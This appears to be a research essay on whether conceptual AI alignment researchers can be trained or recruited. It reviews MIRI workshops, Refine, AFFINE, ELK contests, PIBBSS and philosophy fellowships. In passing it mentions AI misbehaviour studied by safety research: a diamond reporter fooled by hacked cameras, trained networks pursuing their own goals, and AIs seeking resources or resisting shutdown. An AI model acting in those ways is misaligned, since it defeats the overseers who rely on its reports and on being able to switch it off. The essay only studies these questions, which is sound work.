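camera 1 = d or h₁

camera 2 = d or h₂

A reporter that says "safe" whenever both cameras show a diamond fails if someone hacks both, whereas a reporter that tracks d (whether the diamond is there) does not. If a single hack, h, always affects both cameras, each camera's line becomes "d or h". Swapping d and h then changes nothing, so no method that works from these two lines alone can tell a diamond from a hack. After a few minutes' work, the theorist knows that the model leaves out something important and can go back to the vault scenario to look for it. One theorist who used such cases on ELK would start to worry after spending about three days on a single step, such as inventing cases, without testing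 the results against another step.

The game is hard to play alone. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* adapts it for newcomers, as a substitute for the feedback that scientists get from experiments. The player writes down a plan for avoiding disaster that they believe has a better than even chance of working, makes its weakest part as concrete as possible, and looks for one or two fatal flaws. For example, the plan might be to build an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. Six months later, another company could build an AI that does act, and the plan would have done nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The player might then propose using the predictions to persuade other companies to stop, and look for the flaw in that. The exercise includes a warning from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that anyone can design a security system that they themselves cannot break. A lone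 player will therefore run out of objections too early and needs someone else to supply more.

Even with a good opponent, players don't learn how likely a failure is. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how he decides that a failure story is convincing enough to make him look for a new method. Shah pointed out that people had raised a serious objection to one of Christiano's methods years before he moved on. Christiano replied that his bar is low, and that a story counts against a method until someone shows it is implausible. But he also recalled discussing the objection at a workshop in about 2016, and still thinking until mid-2017 that the method might work without too many big changes. He had hoped that another part of it would deal with the difficulty. So an expert player can know the right counterexample for a year or so before seeing how much it matters.

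One critic thinks the game teaches players to treat every possible failure as a refutation, so they drop simple methods that might well work and end up with contorted ones that guard against many speculative dangers. The critic would rather ask under what conditions ordinary training makes an AI care about diamonds instead of its own reward, and use experiments to narrow down the answer. Abram Demski, who wrote *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, replied that a builder can argue from probabilities or test an assumption, and the critic accepted that the fault might lie in how people play. But Demski also admitted to a bias against experiments, because he doubts that results from today's systems will hold for far more capable ones, and a group of players who all share that doubt will seldom test anything.

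Conceptual researchers have to tell strong objections from weak ones, and good judges seem to agree fairly well on which are which. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI models that uses 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory, AI risk and other subjects. Experts rated the arguments rather than the conclusions, since people can often tell whether an objection is good without knowing who is right. Between four and six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. From their agreement, the team estimated that an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100 against the human ratings, which Epoch AI explains as a correlation of 0.85.

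That agreement took work. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that a single rating sometimes took more than half an hour, and that the raters met for about eight hours to discuss their disagreements over the 50. The raters were a small group of colleagues who may share blind spots, and in late 2025 only a small minority of the arguments were about AI safety or decision theory. Even so, the result makes it more likely that some people can recognise good conceptual work.

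A learner could use such ratings almost as an answer key, rating an objection first and then reading what the experts thought and why. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a similar method that worked on a language model, which learned from the experts' ratings and got better at rating critiques it had not seen. It improved mostly at spotting poor critiques, which is probably easier than recognising good ones.

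### Research taste

Choosing what to try is harder to practise, and small differences in judgment compound over several steps. If a proof takes four steps and a researcher picks the right move 80% of the time at each one, the proof succeeds 41% of the time. At 60% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, argues that research taste is mostly learned in a series of posts that begins with *How I Think About My Research Process*. He uses "taste" to mean all the judgment calls in a project, including which odd result to pursue and which experiment would settle a question. He compares a newcomer's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many examples with known outcomes. He thinks talent matters, but that people acquire taste slowly mainly because the examples arrive slowly. A researcher may learn within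 days whether an experiment was well designed, but only after months whether the whole project was a good idea.

Nanda therefore advises people to write down predictions and review them later, and to get extra examples from a mentor. The student guesses what the mentor will say before asking a question, then works out why if the guess was wrong. This is much faster than waiting for results, because a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, while a big experiment to test one of them might take a month. One researcher recalled getting stuck on the mathematics of a master's thesis and making more progress in an hour with a doctoral student than in several hours alone. A professor then took fifteen minutes to find something that worked.

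Nanda wrote his advice for experimenters, but he hopes it will be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that". It probably does carry over to finding flaws, because a learner can predict where a proposal will break and often check the prediction the same day. It probably carries over less well to choosing problems. An experimenter's mentor has judgement worth copying because many experiments have corrected it. A conceptual mentor has had far fewer corrections, so a student who learns to predict that mentor perfectly may have learned only the mentor's opinions. Nanda also warns that researchers tend to become confident long before their intuitions become accurate. Experimenters usually lose this overconfidence when a project they believed in fails, but a conceptual researcher could keep it for a decade. Conceptual researchers also can't safely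 learn taste in an experimental field and bring it with them, since Nanda finds that taste often transfers badly between fields.

### What mentors look for, and what students copy

An interviewer working for MATS asked seven current and former mentors what had set apart their most promising students in the program's summer and autumn 2022 cohorts. The mentors mentioned staying energetic without a clear direction and being resourceful when stuck, including by asking others for help. They also valued skill with language models, clear communication, and a concrete picture of how AI could go wrong. They disagreed about how students acquire that picture. One said that nothing replaces working closely with a mentor who has it, while others thought that it takes a long time thinking about the problem for oneself.

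The interviewer noticed that junior people tend to worry about not being clever enough, but the mentors hardly mentioned cleverness. One commenter suggested that mentors may feel awkward saying their best students were smarter, but the interviewer had listened for polite substitutes, such as "better judgment", and rarely heard them. Another commenter pointed out that most of the qualities on the list correlate with intelligence. MATS had also chosen its students before the mentors met them, so differences in intelligence within the group may have been too small to stand out.

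A researcher who had supervised people in machine learning for about eight years partly agreed with the mentors. The researcher would almost always prefer someone in the top tenth on two or three of the listed qualities to a mathematics olympiad star who was no more than fairly good at any of them. But the researcher also thought it very likely that some theoretical areas of alignment need to recruit for something like genius. The study is therefore better evidence about experimental work than about conceptual work.

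Close mentoring also has a drawback that Conjecture described, which is that students absorb the mentor's assumptions about what the problem is. Most of the advice in Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) is about avoiding this. He worked on those problems for about a decade and has mentored a number of people with what he calls "unknown success". He tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to other people on many important questions without noticing, and to find those questions and start doubting the answers.

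He also wants them to play the builder-breaker game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. They might break five existing proposals, later invent one or two of their own, and break those too. Beginners should work on complete proposals, because someone who works on a single component can always assume that another component handles the hard part. When an idea fails, they should draw a sweeping conclusion and then attack it. For example, someone who has studied a chess program and found it too simple to reveal much about minds might ask whether anything that isn't like a mind will be equally uninformative.

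He suggests that mentors give their most motivated students firm but very abstract advice, like a climbing coach who tells a student to try a wider range of methods instead of saying where to put a foot. He also asks mentors to consider what general lesson a student would take from a piece of advice. For example, a mentor who says to trust a particular expert on some key question is teaching the student to trust someone on key questions, which he thinks is usually wrong.

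Benson-Tilsen's caution about copying a mentor is nearly the reverse of Nanda's advice to practise predicting the mentor, but a teacher could use both for different parts of the skill. Students can safely copy the way a mentor hunts for counterexamples, because they can check each counterexample. They can't check the mentor's view of which problems matter, so copying that view does harm, and Benson-Tilsen's caution makes sense there. But a student who gets only abstract hints, as he recommends, also gets less correction. His own advice is also partly open to his objection, because he recommends reading Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and not much more, so his students start with one person's account of the problem.

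Of the listed qualities, persistence is the easiest for outsiders to support, with money and time. In the comments on his post, Benson-Tilsen said he had suggested to about ten people that they take an ordinary job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He does not know whether this has worked for anyone, except perhaps a few who ended up at MIRI, himself included. He guesses that most people who try it adopt their employer's opinions and lose the motivation for anything else. He thinks the obvious way to test whether someone can contribute is to pay them for one to four years of independent investigation, which he admits is expensive. It might cost less than it sounds, because he expects most people who are getting nowhere to notice and give up fairly soon, though he says the work may often take perseverance.

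## What happened when programs set out to produce conceptual researchers?

The best-documented attempts to produce conceptual researchers were all much shorter than the one to four years of paid investigation that Benson-Tilsen proposes. MIRI's workshops and summer schools in the 2010s lasted between two days and three weeks. Conjecture's incubator, Refine, ran for three months in 2022, and a seminar called AFFINE ran for a month in 2026. None had a comparison group, so most of the evidence is about who came, what they could already do, and what they did afterwards.

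### MIRI's workshops

In November 2012 four people, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, met in Berkeley for a week to study how an AI that rewrites itself could trust its next version. This was the first of MIRI's research workshops, many of which dealt with agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are. MIRI held five more in 2013 and told people who wanted to work there to apply to attend one.

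In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI wrote that people who had not been following the research for long found it difficult to contribute, and that they needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. It decided to hold research workshops mostly or only for "veterans". It planned tutorials for everyone else, but where recruiting conflicted with building up a field, it would put recruiting first.

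MIRI hired two researchers in 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. MIRI (2014) reported that Fallenstein had attended four workshops, and that Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses before the one he attended. Soares had therefore already learned a good deal on his own.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists who came to each event. The table combines those lists with the hires in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), *2015 in review* (2016) and *2017 in review* (2018), leaving out two engineers.

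| Researcher | First workshop listed | Joined MIRI's staff | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | April 2013 | April 2014 | 12 months |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | April 2014 | 4 months |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | March 2015 | 23 months |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | August 2015 | 28 months |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | September 2015 | 29 months |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | December 2015 | 7 months |
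| Abram Demski | July 2013 | 2017 | about 4 years |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | 2017 | about 2 years |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | August 2016 | 2017 | about 1 year |

All nine had attended a workshop before they joined MIRI, typically about two years before. This is some evidence that people need a long time with MIRI's problems to develop the skill. But part of the delay was probably due to a lack of money. MIRI had only three researchers at the start of 2015 and doubled that number during a year of record fundraising, so some of these people may have been good enough much earlier. People also choose whether to return to a workshop, and those who are doing well are presumably more likely to.

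The same lists give a rough idea of how many people MIRI had to meet to find one it wanted. Eleven outsiders came to the three-week workshop in April 2013. Four of them later joined the staff, and MIRI offered a job to a fifth. In 2015 MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops for a total of 40 outsiders. By the end of 2017 three of the 40 had joined the staff, and one of those, Demski, had first come in 2013. The longer workshop may have taught people more, but it is at least as likely that the first people to give up three weeks for an obscure problem were unusually keen and already knew a lot.

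### The summer fellows programs

MIRI's clearest attempt at training researchers was its Summer Fellows Program. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, first ran it in July 2015. CFAR (2015) announced a free three-week course "designed to increase participants' ability to do technical research" on aligning superintelligent AI. It interviewed applicants and planned to run the course only if it found at least 14 good participants.

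CFAR wrote in its review of the year that it wanted to show it could sometimes improve people's thinking enough for them to do work that lacked talented people. It had also drafted a measure of how "strategically useful" participants were before and after its teaching, which might have given some evidence of whether the training worked. CFAR found the measure too unwieldy and socially awkward to use regularly, and then largely dropped its earlier goals to run the fellows program.

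Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, called the program a resounding success. One participant thought that was a little strong. They did not feel they had gained any skills, and doubted that others had. They thought that new ideas, changed views and meeting people were more than enough to explain the hires. Soares replied that he had never claimed to have developed skill in the median participant, and had expected to nudge a few people slightly towards alignment research. He considered it a resounding success if even one very talented person became an alignment researcher who otherwise would not have, and he would have been astonished if half the participants had.

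By this standard, a program succeeds when it changes what a talented person works on, even if it doesn't make them better at research. That may be well worth three weeks, but it is recruitment, and it makes little difference to how many people could do the work.

The program's best-known recruit, Scott Garrabrant, fits this description. He came in 2015 while finishing a doctorate in mathematics and joined the staff that December. He then led MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should come to expect 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof that they are equally common. Soares considered logical induction MIRI's most important result in five years. But Garrabrant was already capable before the three-week program, as was Mihály Bárász, who received the other job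 offer that came out of that summer's events. CFAR notes that Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's problems before the program began, and he had also attended a MIRI workshop that May. Bárász had been at the first workshop, and MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) mentions his perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a paper on which he was the lead author.

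MIRI's 2016 summer program lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, from undergraduates to assistant professors. They spent four days on CFAR's reasoning techniques, two on a course about MIRI's research and three working on research problems together. Three more days were for activities such as forecasting practice, discussions of security mindset and meetings with MIRI's researchers. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) called developing problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions the "primary focus", but the only results it counted were three researchers hired from the 2015 program, one full-time and two part-time.

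Admission then became much more selective. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so the share of applicants admitted fell from 40% to less than 18%. MIRI thought the 2018 program dug into alignment problems better than earlier ones had, and participants wrote many essays at the end. The teaching had become more mathematical, which may have helped. But the staff had also chosen from a much larger pool, and stronger participants would have written better essays under the old teaching too.

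### MIRI turns to searching

By 2018 MIRI had also started research that involved building software. It expected to grow quickly because the skills this work needed were "a lot easier to hire for" than those its mathematical work needed. That year MIRI and CFAR ran eight AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops for programmers. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. Later workshops in the series had about 15 people each, so if the 2018 ones were similar, MIRI hired one of about 120 participants full-time that year.

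MIRI added eight research staff in the two years to the end of 2019, and MIRI (2019) wrote that it typically hired from these workshops. The workshops lasted four and a half days, long enough to get to know someone but too short to teach much beyond an introduction. MIRI said the summer fellows program played a similar role for mathematicians.

Internships gave people more time. In 2018 MIRI spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average, and by the following spring it wanted to hire three of them. Evan Hubinger, an intern that year, was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which studies how a trained network could end up pursuing goals of its own. Garrabrant, one of the co-authors, considered the paper as important as MIRI's main account of its research problems. Hubinger joined MIRI's staff in 2019, and the organiser of Refine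 later named him as a model conceptual researcher.

Hubinger's case is probably the best evidence for training in MIRI's record, because he did important conceptual work soon after close contact with experienced theorists. But by the time he joined the staff, he had also designed a programming language, worked as a software engineer at Google and interned at OpenAI, so there is no way to tell how much his months at MIRI added.

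MIRI's programs clearly worked as a way to find researchers, and MIRI said so when it explained where its hires came from. It is unknown whether the programs also trained researchers, because MIRI reported no measure of what participants could do before and after. Any training effect probably came more from the years some people spent on MIRI's problems between events than from the events themselves.

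### Refine

Conjecture announced Refine in 2022 because Refine's organiser saw no program dedicated to creating independent conceptual researchers. Existing programs, including MATS, mostly placed people under a mentor with an established line of research. Refine was meant to create researchers "with their own radically different agendas". The organiser wanted more people like Wentworth, Christiano, Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy and Steve Byrnes, who each have their own approach.

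He looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", meaning they keep trying new angles on a problem until one works. He also wanted unusual ideas, and treated knowledge of alignment as less important. Conjecture reported that he chose five people: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two were deeply involved in the field, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Each received about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing.

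Participants spent two weeks reading and arguing about the history and philosophy of science and about what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions and limits with the organiser. They then worked on the questions it raised if it seemed worth extending, or wrote up what they had learned and started on another. The organiser was the only mentor at first. He worked as a generalist who would find flaws in any approach, so that participants would not absorb one researcher's view of the problem.

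A few weeks after Refine ended, the person who ran it scored the result as 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

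He blamed three things. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, a community interested in reasoning well, so he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. His selection was also too lenient. To work independently straight after a program, a person needs to want to do conceptual alignment soon, cope with the emotional and material hardship of working alone, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. All five participants were weak on at least one of these. Finally, the teaching had consisted mostly of discussion and feedback on ideas. He would now begin with explicit exercises, a broad survey of current research, and an effort to find as many holes as possible in existing accounts of the problem.

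Two of these faults are about finding people and one is about training them, so the organiser did not take a side. He thought better teaching would have sped things up. He wrote that all five had a deep understanding of the alignment problem by the end, and that several outside researchers agreed, though others gave negative feedback. He added that some of the five had already been working in alignment, which may partly explain their understanding.

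### What 0 out of 5 can show

Five people are too few to show that a program like Refine can't work. Suppose that each participant has the same chance, p, of becoming the kind of researcher Refine wanted, and that one person's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that all five fall short is then

(1 − p)⁵

A program that succeeds with one person in ten would produce no successes in 59% of cohorts of five. With a success rate of 20%, this would still happen about a third of the time. The chance falls to 5% only when the success rate reaches about 45%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, Refine's result of no successes among five people rules out only success rates above roughly 45%.

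A 10% success rate would have been excellent. The field had few researchers of the kind the organiser wanted; he named five and mentioned that there were others. Stipends for a cohort of five cost about $45,000, so at 10% the program would have paid about $90,000 in stipends for each such researcher it produced, plus travel, housing and the organiser's time. To rule out a 10% rate with the same confidence, he would have needed 29 participants with no successes.

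We would also expect this result under any of the explanations for the shortage. If the ability is rare, five people chosen from a small community would probably not include anyone with it. If it is slow to form, three months is too short, and Oesterheld needed six months of full-time work on bargaining before he thought of surrogate goals. If it can be learned only through apprenticeship, a program designed to avoid apprenticeship would fail. If nobody can recognise it in advance, the organiser's selection would not have helped.

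More than a year later, a commenter who had discussed Refine with the organiser judged it more kindly. The commenter thought it harsh to count only new research directions as successes, because even a perfectly run program would rarely produce one and would more often produce variations on existing approaches. Counting those variations, at least two of the five participants succeeded, rather than none. The commenter also thought three months was clearly too short, but a longer program would have to be very good, since it would keep talented people from other work they might do better. Someone else suggested asking experienced researchers whether each participant was well on the way to a promising new direction. That would be a better question soon after a program, because it allows for people who need more time.

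Refine's participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and the organiser expected most or all of the participants to make relevant contributions in future. At least one, Linsefors, stayed in the field and was a mentor at AFFINE in 2026. But she had taken part in a MIRI workshop for research interns in 2018, four years before Refine, so her career is weak evidence that Refine trained anyone.

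The organiser did not run a second cohort because doing it properly would take more effort, he thought MATS was already doing well at producing conceptual researchers, and he believed his own research was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the aim itself, because he wrote that creating new researchers leaves the next generation with the hard question of what needs doing. When a reader asked whether anyone had statistics on programs that try to produce conceptual researchers, he knew of none.

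### AFFINE

AFFINE's organisers shared Wentworth's complaint that funders reward work others can easily judge, and added that most programs want results within months. The quickest way for a newcomer to produce something is to work within an existing framing of the problem, even if that framing is wrong. The organisers also expected AI to take over much of the work on well-defined problems before it could handle less defined ones, so they thought finding the right questions was the skill most worth teaching.

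AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* invited "promising newcomers" to spend 28 April to 28 May at Hostačov, near Prague. So many people applied that the organisers added an online version, open to people anywhere, which Bagiński and Roberts announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*. Thirty people took part in the in-person seminar. Most had a background in science, technology or mathematics, and their knowledge of alignment varied.

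The organisers asked for no papers or projects. According to AFFINE, participants did not believe this at first and tried to work out what the staff secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them outright that they were there for ambitious theory and should not attempt anything empirical, or anything on which they could make real headway in a month.

Participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to mark topics they were willing to explain, and others could book sessions with them. The organisers said they did this because there are too few good mentors, and because they thought following a mentor discourages the independence a future theorist needs. Explaining an idea also forces people to reorganise their own understanding of it.

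If people can learn the skill only from those who have it, newcomers should not be able to teach each other well. AFFINE is a poor test of this because it also had 19 mentors, including Kosoy and Demski, who gave talks, workshops and individual advice, though some were there for only part of the month. Participants who improved may have learned from the mentors. The organisers believe that most learning happened between participants, and they want to leave more time for it.

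In a survey a month after the AFFINE seminar, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8, and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 other people from the seminar and would consider asking more than ten for small favours, such as reviewing a post.

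These are good scores, but they don't measure research ability. People can enjoy a month of conversation with clever, like-minded people without getting better at research. Refine's participants all said they would highly recommend it, but its organiser counted no successes. When CFAR asked people whether they were glad they came to its ordinary workshops, typical scores were 9 or 10 out of 10. The rating for understanding could also mislead, because someone who came away with a confident but mistaken picture of alignment would report a large effect, while someone who learned how little they understood might report a smaller one.

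The figures about contacts are more useful. Beginners seldom know anyone who could give them feedback, so having ten people to ask makes their research more likely to improve, though the figures don't show that it did.

AFFINE's organisers attach little importance to the numbers. They wrote that they could not measure whether participants had learned to think freely, but they believed it had happened and pointed to the many whiteboards participants filled. Asking for no output removed the pressure that pushes people like Wentworth's Bob towards easy problems, but it also left outsiders with nothing to judge.

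They want the next seminar to begin with the hard problems and include workshops on the builder-breaker game, much as Refine's organiser concluded in 2022 that he should have started by finding holes in existing ideas. As a partial remedy that fits these plans, participants could critique an unfamiliar alignment proposal in the first week and another in the last, and experienced researchers could rate the objections without knowing which week they came from. This would show whether participants had improved at finding flaws, but not whether they had improved at having ideas or choosing problems.

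AFFINE is also large enough, unlike Refine, for a lack of successes to be informative. If each participant had a 10% chance of becoming a strong conceptual researcher, the chance that none of the 30 did would be about 4%. If experienced researchers assessed all 30 several years from now and found no strong ones, we could fairly confidently rule out a success rate of 10% or more. If they found three or four, they would still need to find out how good those people were when they arrived.

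Some participants did not intend to become researchers, which would lower the count. They worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to, and told the organisers that AFFINE had been more useful to them than governance events. The organisers first considered their presence a mistake but now plan to invite such people deliberately.

AFFINE has scheduled another month-long seminar for January and wants to start a similar but longer fellowship. The fellowship would be a better test of whether people can learn this kind of research slowly, if it pays them for long enough and someone tracks the applicants it rejects.

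## Can people of proven ability be brought in from outside the field?

Refine's organiser regretted advertising only among effective altruists and rationalists. Other organisations have recruited more widely, through open contests and programs for biologists, philosophers and mathematicians. If the ability is rare but recognisable, some people in other fields should have it and do well in alignment soon after they arrive. If it comes mostly from years of work on alignment problems, even brilliant newcomers should struggle at first.

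### Open contests

A contest is a cheap way to search for talent, because the organisers pay only for good entries. An early one, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019. According to LessWrong, it drew 40 entries in its first round and 37 in its second, but only 12 and 10 in the last two. The organisers thought the prize lacked prestige, and running it took a lot of their time.

The ELK contest of 2022 offered more money and attracted more people. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and honourable mentions of $1,000. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people had sent in 30 proposals by mid-January, and eight of them shared $70,000. A success rate of nearly a third is high for an ability thought to be very rare, although people who think they have a good idea are more likely to enter.

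The Center would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he had not sat on its board. Karnofsky had funded alignment work for years but was not a technical researcher. He estimated that his proposals took 20 to 30 hours. He thought they had taught him the ELK report well enough to find flaws in it, but he wasn't excited about the proposals as progress on alignment. So a capable person could reach the prize standard in less than a week of full-time work, and that standard was well below what people expect of a strong conceptual researcher.

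Later entrants also had help. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, staff could post an idea that several people had submitted, along with a counterexample, and later entries had to answer every counterexample posted so far. The contest therefore partly served as training in the builder-breaker game, and some winners may have learned what they needed during it.

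At least two first-round winners went on to work in the field. Sam Marks, who won the largest prize, later did alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who won one prize alone and shared another with Holly Mandel, joined the Center, and in 2025 he was a confirmed attendee of a theory conference run by Iliad. But Hilton was already working at OpenAI when he entered the contest, so he did not come from outside AI. The Center does not seem to have published how many of the other winners stayed in the field.

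### Scientists from other disciplines

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. In the summer of 2022 it paid 20 fellows $3,000 a month for twelve weeks to work with 14 alignment researchers as mentors. About five were philosophers, four were neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four were physicists or studied complex systems, and three were biologists. Many fellows knew little or nothing about AI risk, so the program began with six weeks of reading about it.

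PIBBSS had no trouble attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists. It did less well with biologists and computational social scientists, and worst with legal and political theorists, institutional economists and theoretical sociologists. Presumably a neuroscientist can see at once how to study an artificial network, whereas a political theorist first has to work out what to study. The pattern continued in 2023, when most projects concerned brains, organisms and other natural systems. One exception was Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, who proposed changes to liability law that would make AI developers pay for the risks they create.

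PIBBSS's organisers judged that six to ten of their 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on a promising line of research. That is a much lower standard than Refine's organiser used the same year. PIBBSS's organisers were also grading their own program while applying for money to run it again.

Fellows with little research experience found the summer harder, and the organisers became less willing to accept people without graduate-level experience. The 18 fellows of 2023 had about three more years of research experience on average, and most were finishing a doctorate or had recently done so. Nora and Dusan report in *Retrospective* that they were considerably more excited about the research that year. But they had also started asking each fellow for three progress reports and brought everyone together in Prague for six weeks. Either change could explain some of the improvement.

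The 2023 program is some evidence against the claim that the skill can be learned only by apprenticeship. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor, and the organisers thought this went well, though they allowed it only for people who had shown they could work alone. One mentor said that a project had come out close to the best he could have hoped for with very little guidance from him. Another mentor learned a theorem from a fellow, who proved that an agent sticks to its earlier plans exactly when its way of making decisions meets a weak version of the condition that the agent would not want to replace it. These fellows had evidently learned to do research elsewhere.

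Researchers from other fields could not always use their existing methods in alignment. One fellow concluded that techniques from computational neuroscience cannot simply be transferred to interpretability, and that some may be useless there. In 2022, fellows who wanted to apply ideas such as evolution to the training of current AI systems needed to know more machine learning than PIBBSS managed to teach them. Fellows with academic careers also tended to aim for finished papers, so other researchers saw and criticised their ideas later than if they had posted them on a forum.

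### Philosophers

Philosophy is probably the existing discipline closest to conceptual alignment research, since philosophers also work by argument and get little empirical feedback. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) invited doctoral students and postdocs to work on conceptual problems at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, from January to August 2023. It offered $60,000 plus student fees and help with housing, and the center hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave $1,433,000 towards the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. It therefore spent at most about $119,000 per philosopher on the fellowship, while each participant in Refine received a $9,000 stipend.

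The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports that the philosophers wrote eighteen papers, on subjects that include interpretability and how to keep an AI open to correction. Elliott Thornley released a draft called *There are No Coherence Theorems* on 20 February, within two months of the fellowship's start. Alignment theorists often cite "coherence theorems" to argue that a very capable AI would act as though it were maximising the expected value of a single score, because an agent that did not could end up worse off by its own standards than it needed to be. Thornley argued that no theorem shows that such an agent faces this risk.

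In October he released a second draft, with three theorems about the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that does useful work without trying to influence whether people switch it off. Dmitri Gallow, another fellow, examined the common claim that AIs with almost any goal would seek resources and resist shutdown.

The fellowship gave Thornley money, time and people to talk to, but he presumably learned to take apart a standard argument as a philosopher, since he can hardly have learned it in seven weeks. His case is good evidence that the ability to find flaws transfers. The number of papers shows much less, because academic philosophers write papers for a living and journals do not test whether an idea would help anyone build a safer AI. The fellows' output also included newspaper articles and work on whether AI systems have wellbeing, which may be valuable but does not bear on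 how to align them.

Philosophers can keep working on alignment more easily than most recruits because they don't have to change jobs. Cameron Kirk-Giannini, an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, edited an issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The issue let other academic philosophers publish on the subject and get credit from their own departments.

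### Mathematicians and physicists

Iliad, which runs the conferences where Wentworth met his promising physicists, has since built programs to bring in more such people. It held its third large conference in August 2026, for more than 100 people, and a smaller one on agent foundations in March, for about 35. In January and February it ran a six-week research residency with PIBBSS, with the aim that residents would win funding to continue. It then split the residency into the Iliad Intensive, a month of classes with 20 modules on subjects such as learning theory, interpretability and debate, and the Iliad Fellowship, about three months of research with a mentor.

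Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the first Intensive, in April. It wanted people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but the bar was lower than that sounds. One person who was not a mathematics student had taken courses in calculus and probability and studied linear algebra and real analysis on their own. Iliad told them this would probably have been enough in April. It told another person that a physics degree and a few proof-based courses would be enough. Few of these students were likely close to the level of the physics postdocs Wentworth had in mind.

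Admission has probably become harder since. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) set out four more Intensives between August and November, with places awarded by "estimated mathematical strength". Iliad (2026) then added three Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because so many good people had applied and it expects powerful AI soon. The December cohort will finish in March 2027. Iliad's programs could eventually show whether strong mathematicians become strong alignment theorists, but it is too early to judge the results.

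### What a great mathematician might lack

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist and probably the best-known living mathematician, is the usual test case in this argument. Yudkowsky expects little from geniuses hired to work on alignment because of such a record, while Wentworth's view suggests that someone who knows that much mathematics would soon see where to start.

Levine's survey *Math for AI safety* (2026), written to recruit other mathematicians, presents a theorem about cooperation that helps show what mathematics does and does not supply. Two programs that can read each other's code play a game once. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it defects against a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently. FairBot cooperates if it can prove,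 in a standard system of arithmetic called PA, that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting to prove something about the other. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", and let □φ mean that a proof of φ exists. If there is such a proof, each FairBot will find what it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can verify this reasoning:

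PA ⊢ □φ → φ

Löb's theorem, a result from the 1950s, states that whenever PA can prove a line of this form, it can also prove φ. So both FairBots cooperate. Neither can be exploited, provided that what PA proves about the programs is true.

Once somebody has defined FairBot, a good logician could find this proof quickly. It was probably harder to see that "the other program provably cooperates" is a better condition than "the other program is a copy of me", and that the question matters for AI systems that will deal with one another. The six people who proved the theorem included mathematicians from MIRI's workshops, such as Mihály Bárász and Patrick LaVictoire, as well as Yudkowsky and Christiano. The skill in logic and the skill in choosing the question may have come from different people.

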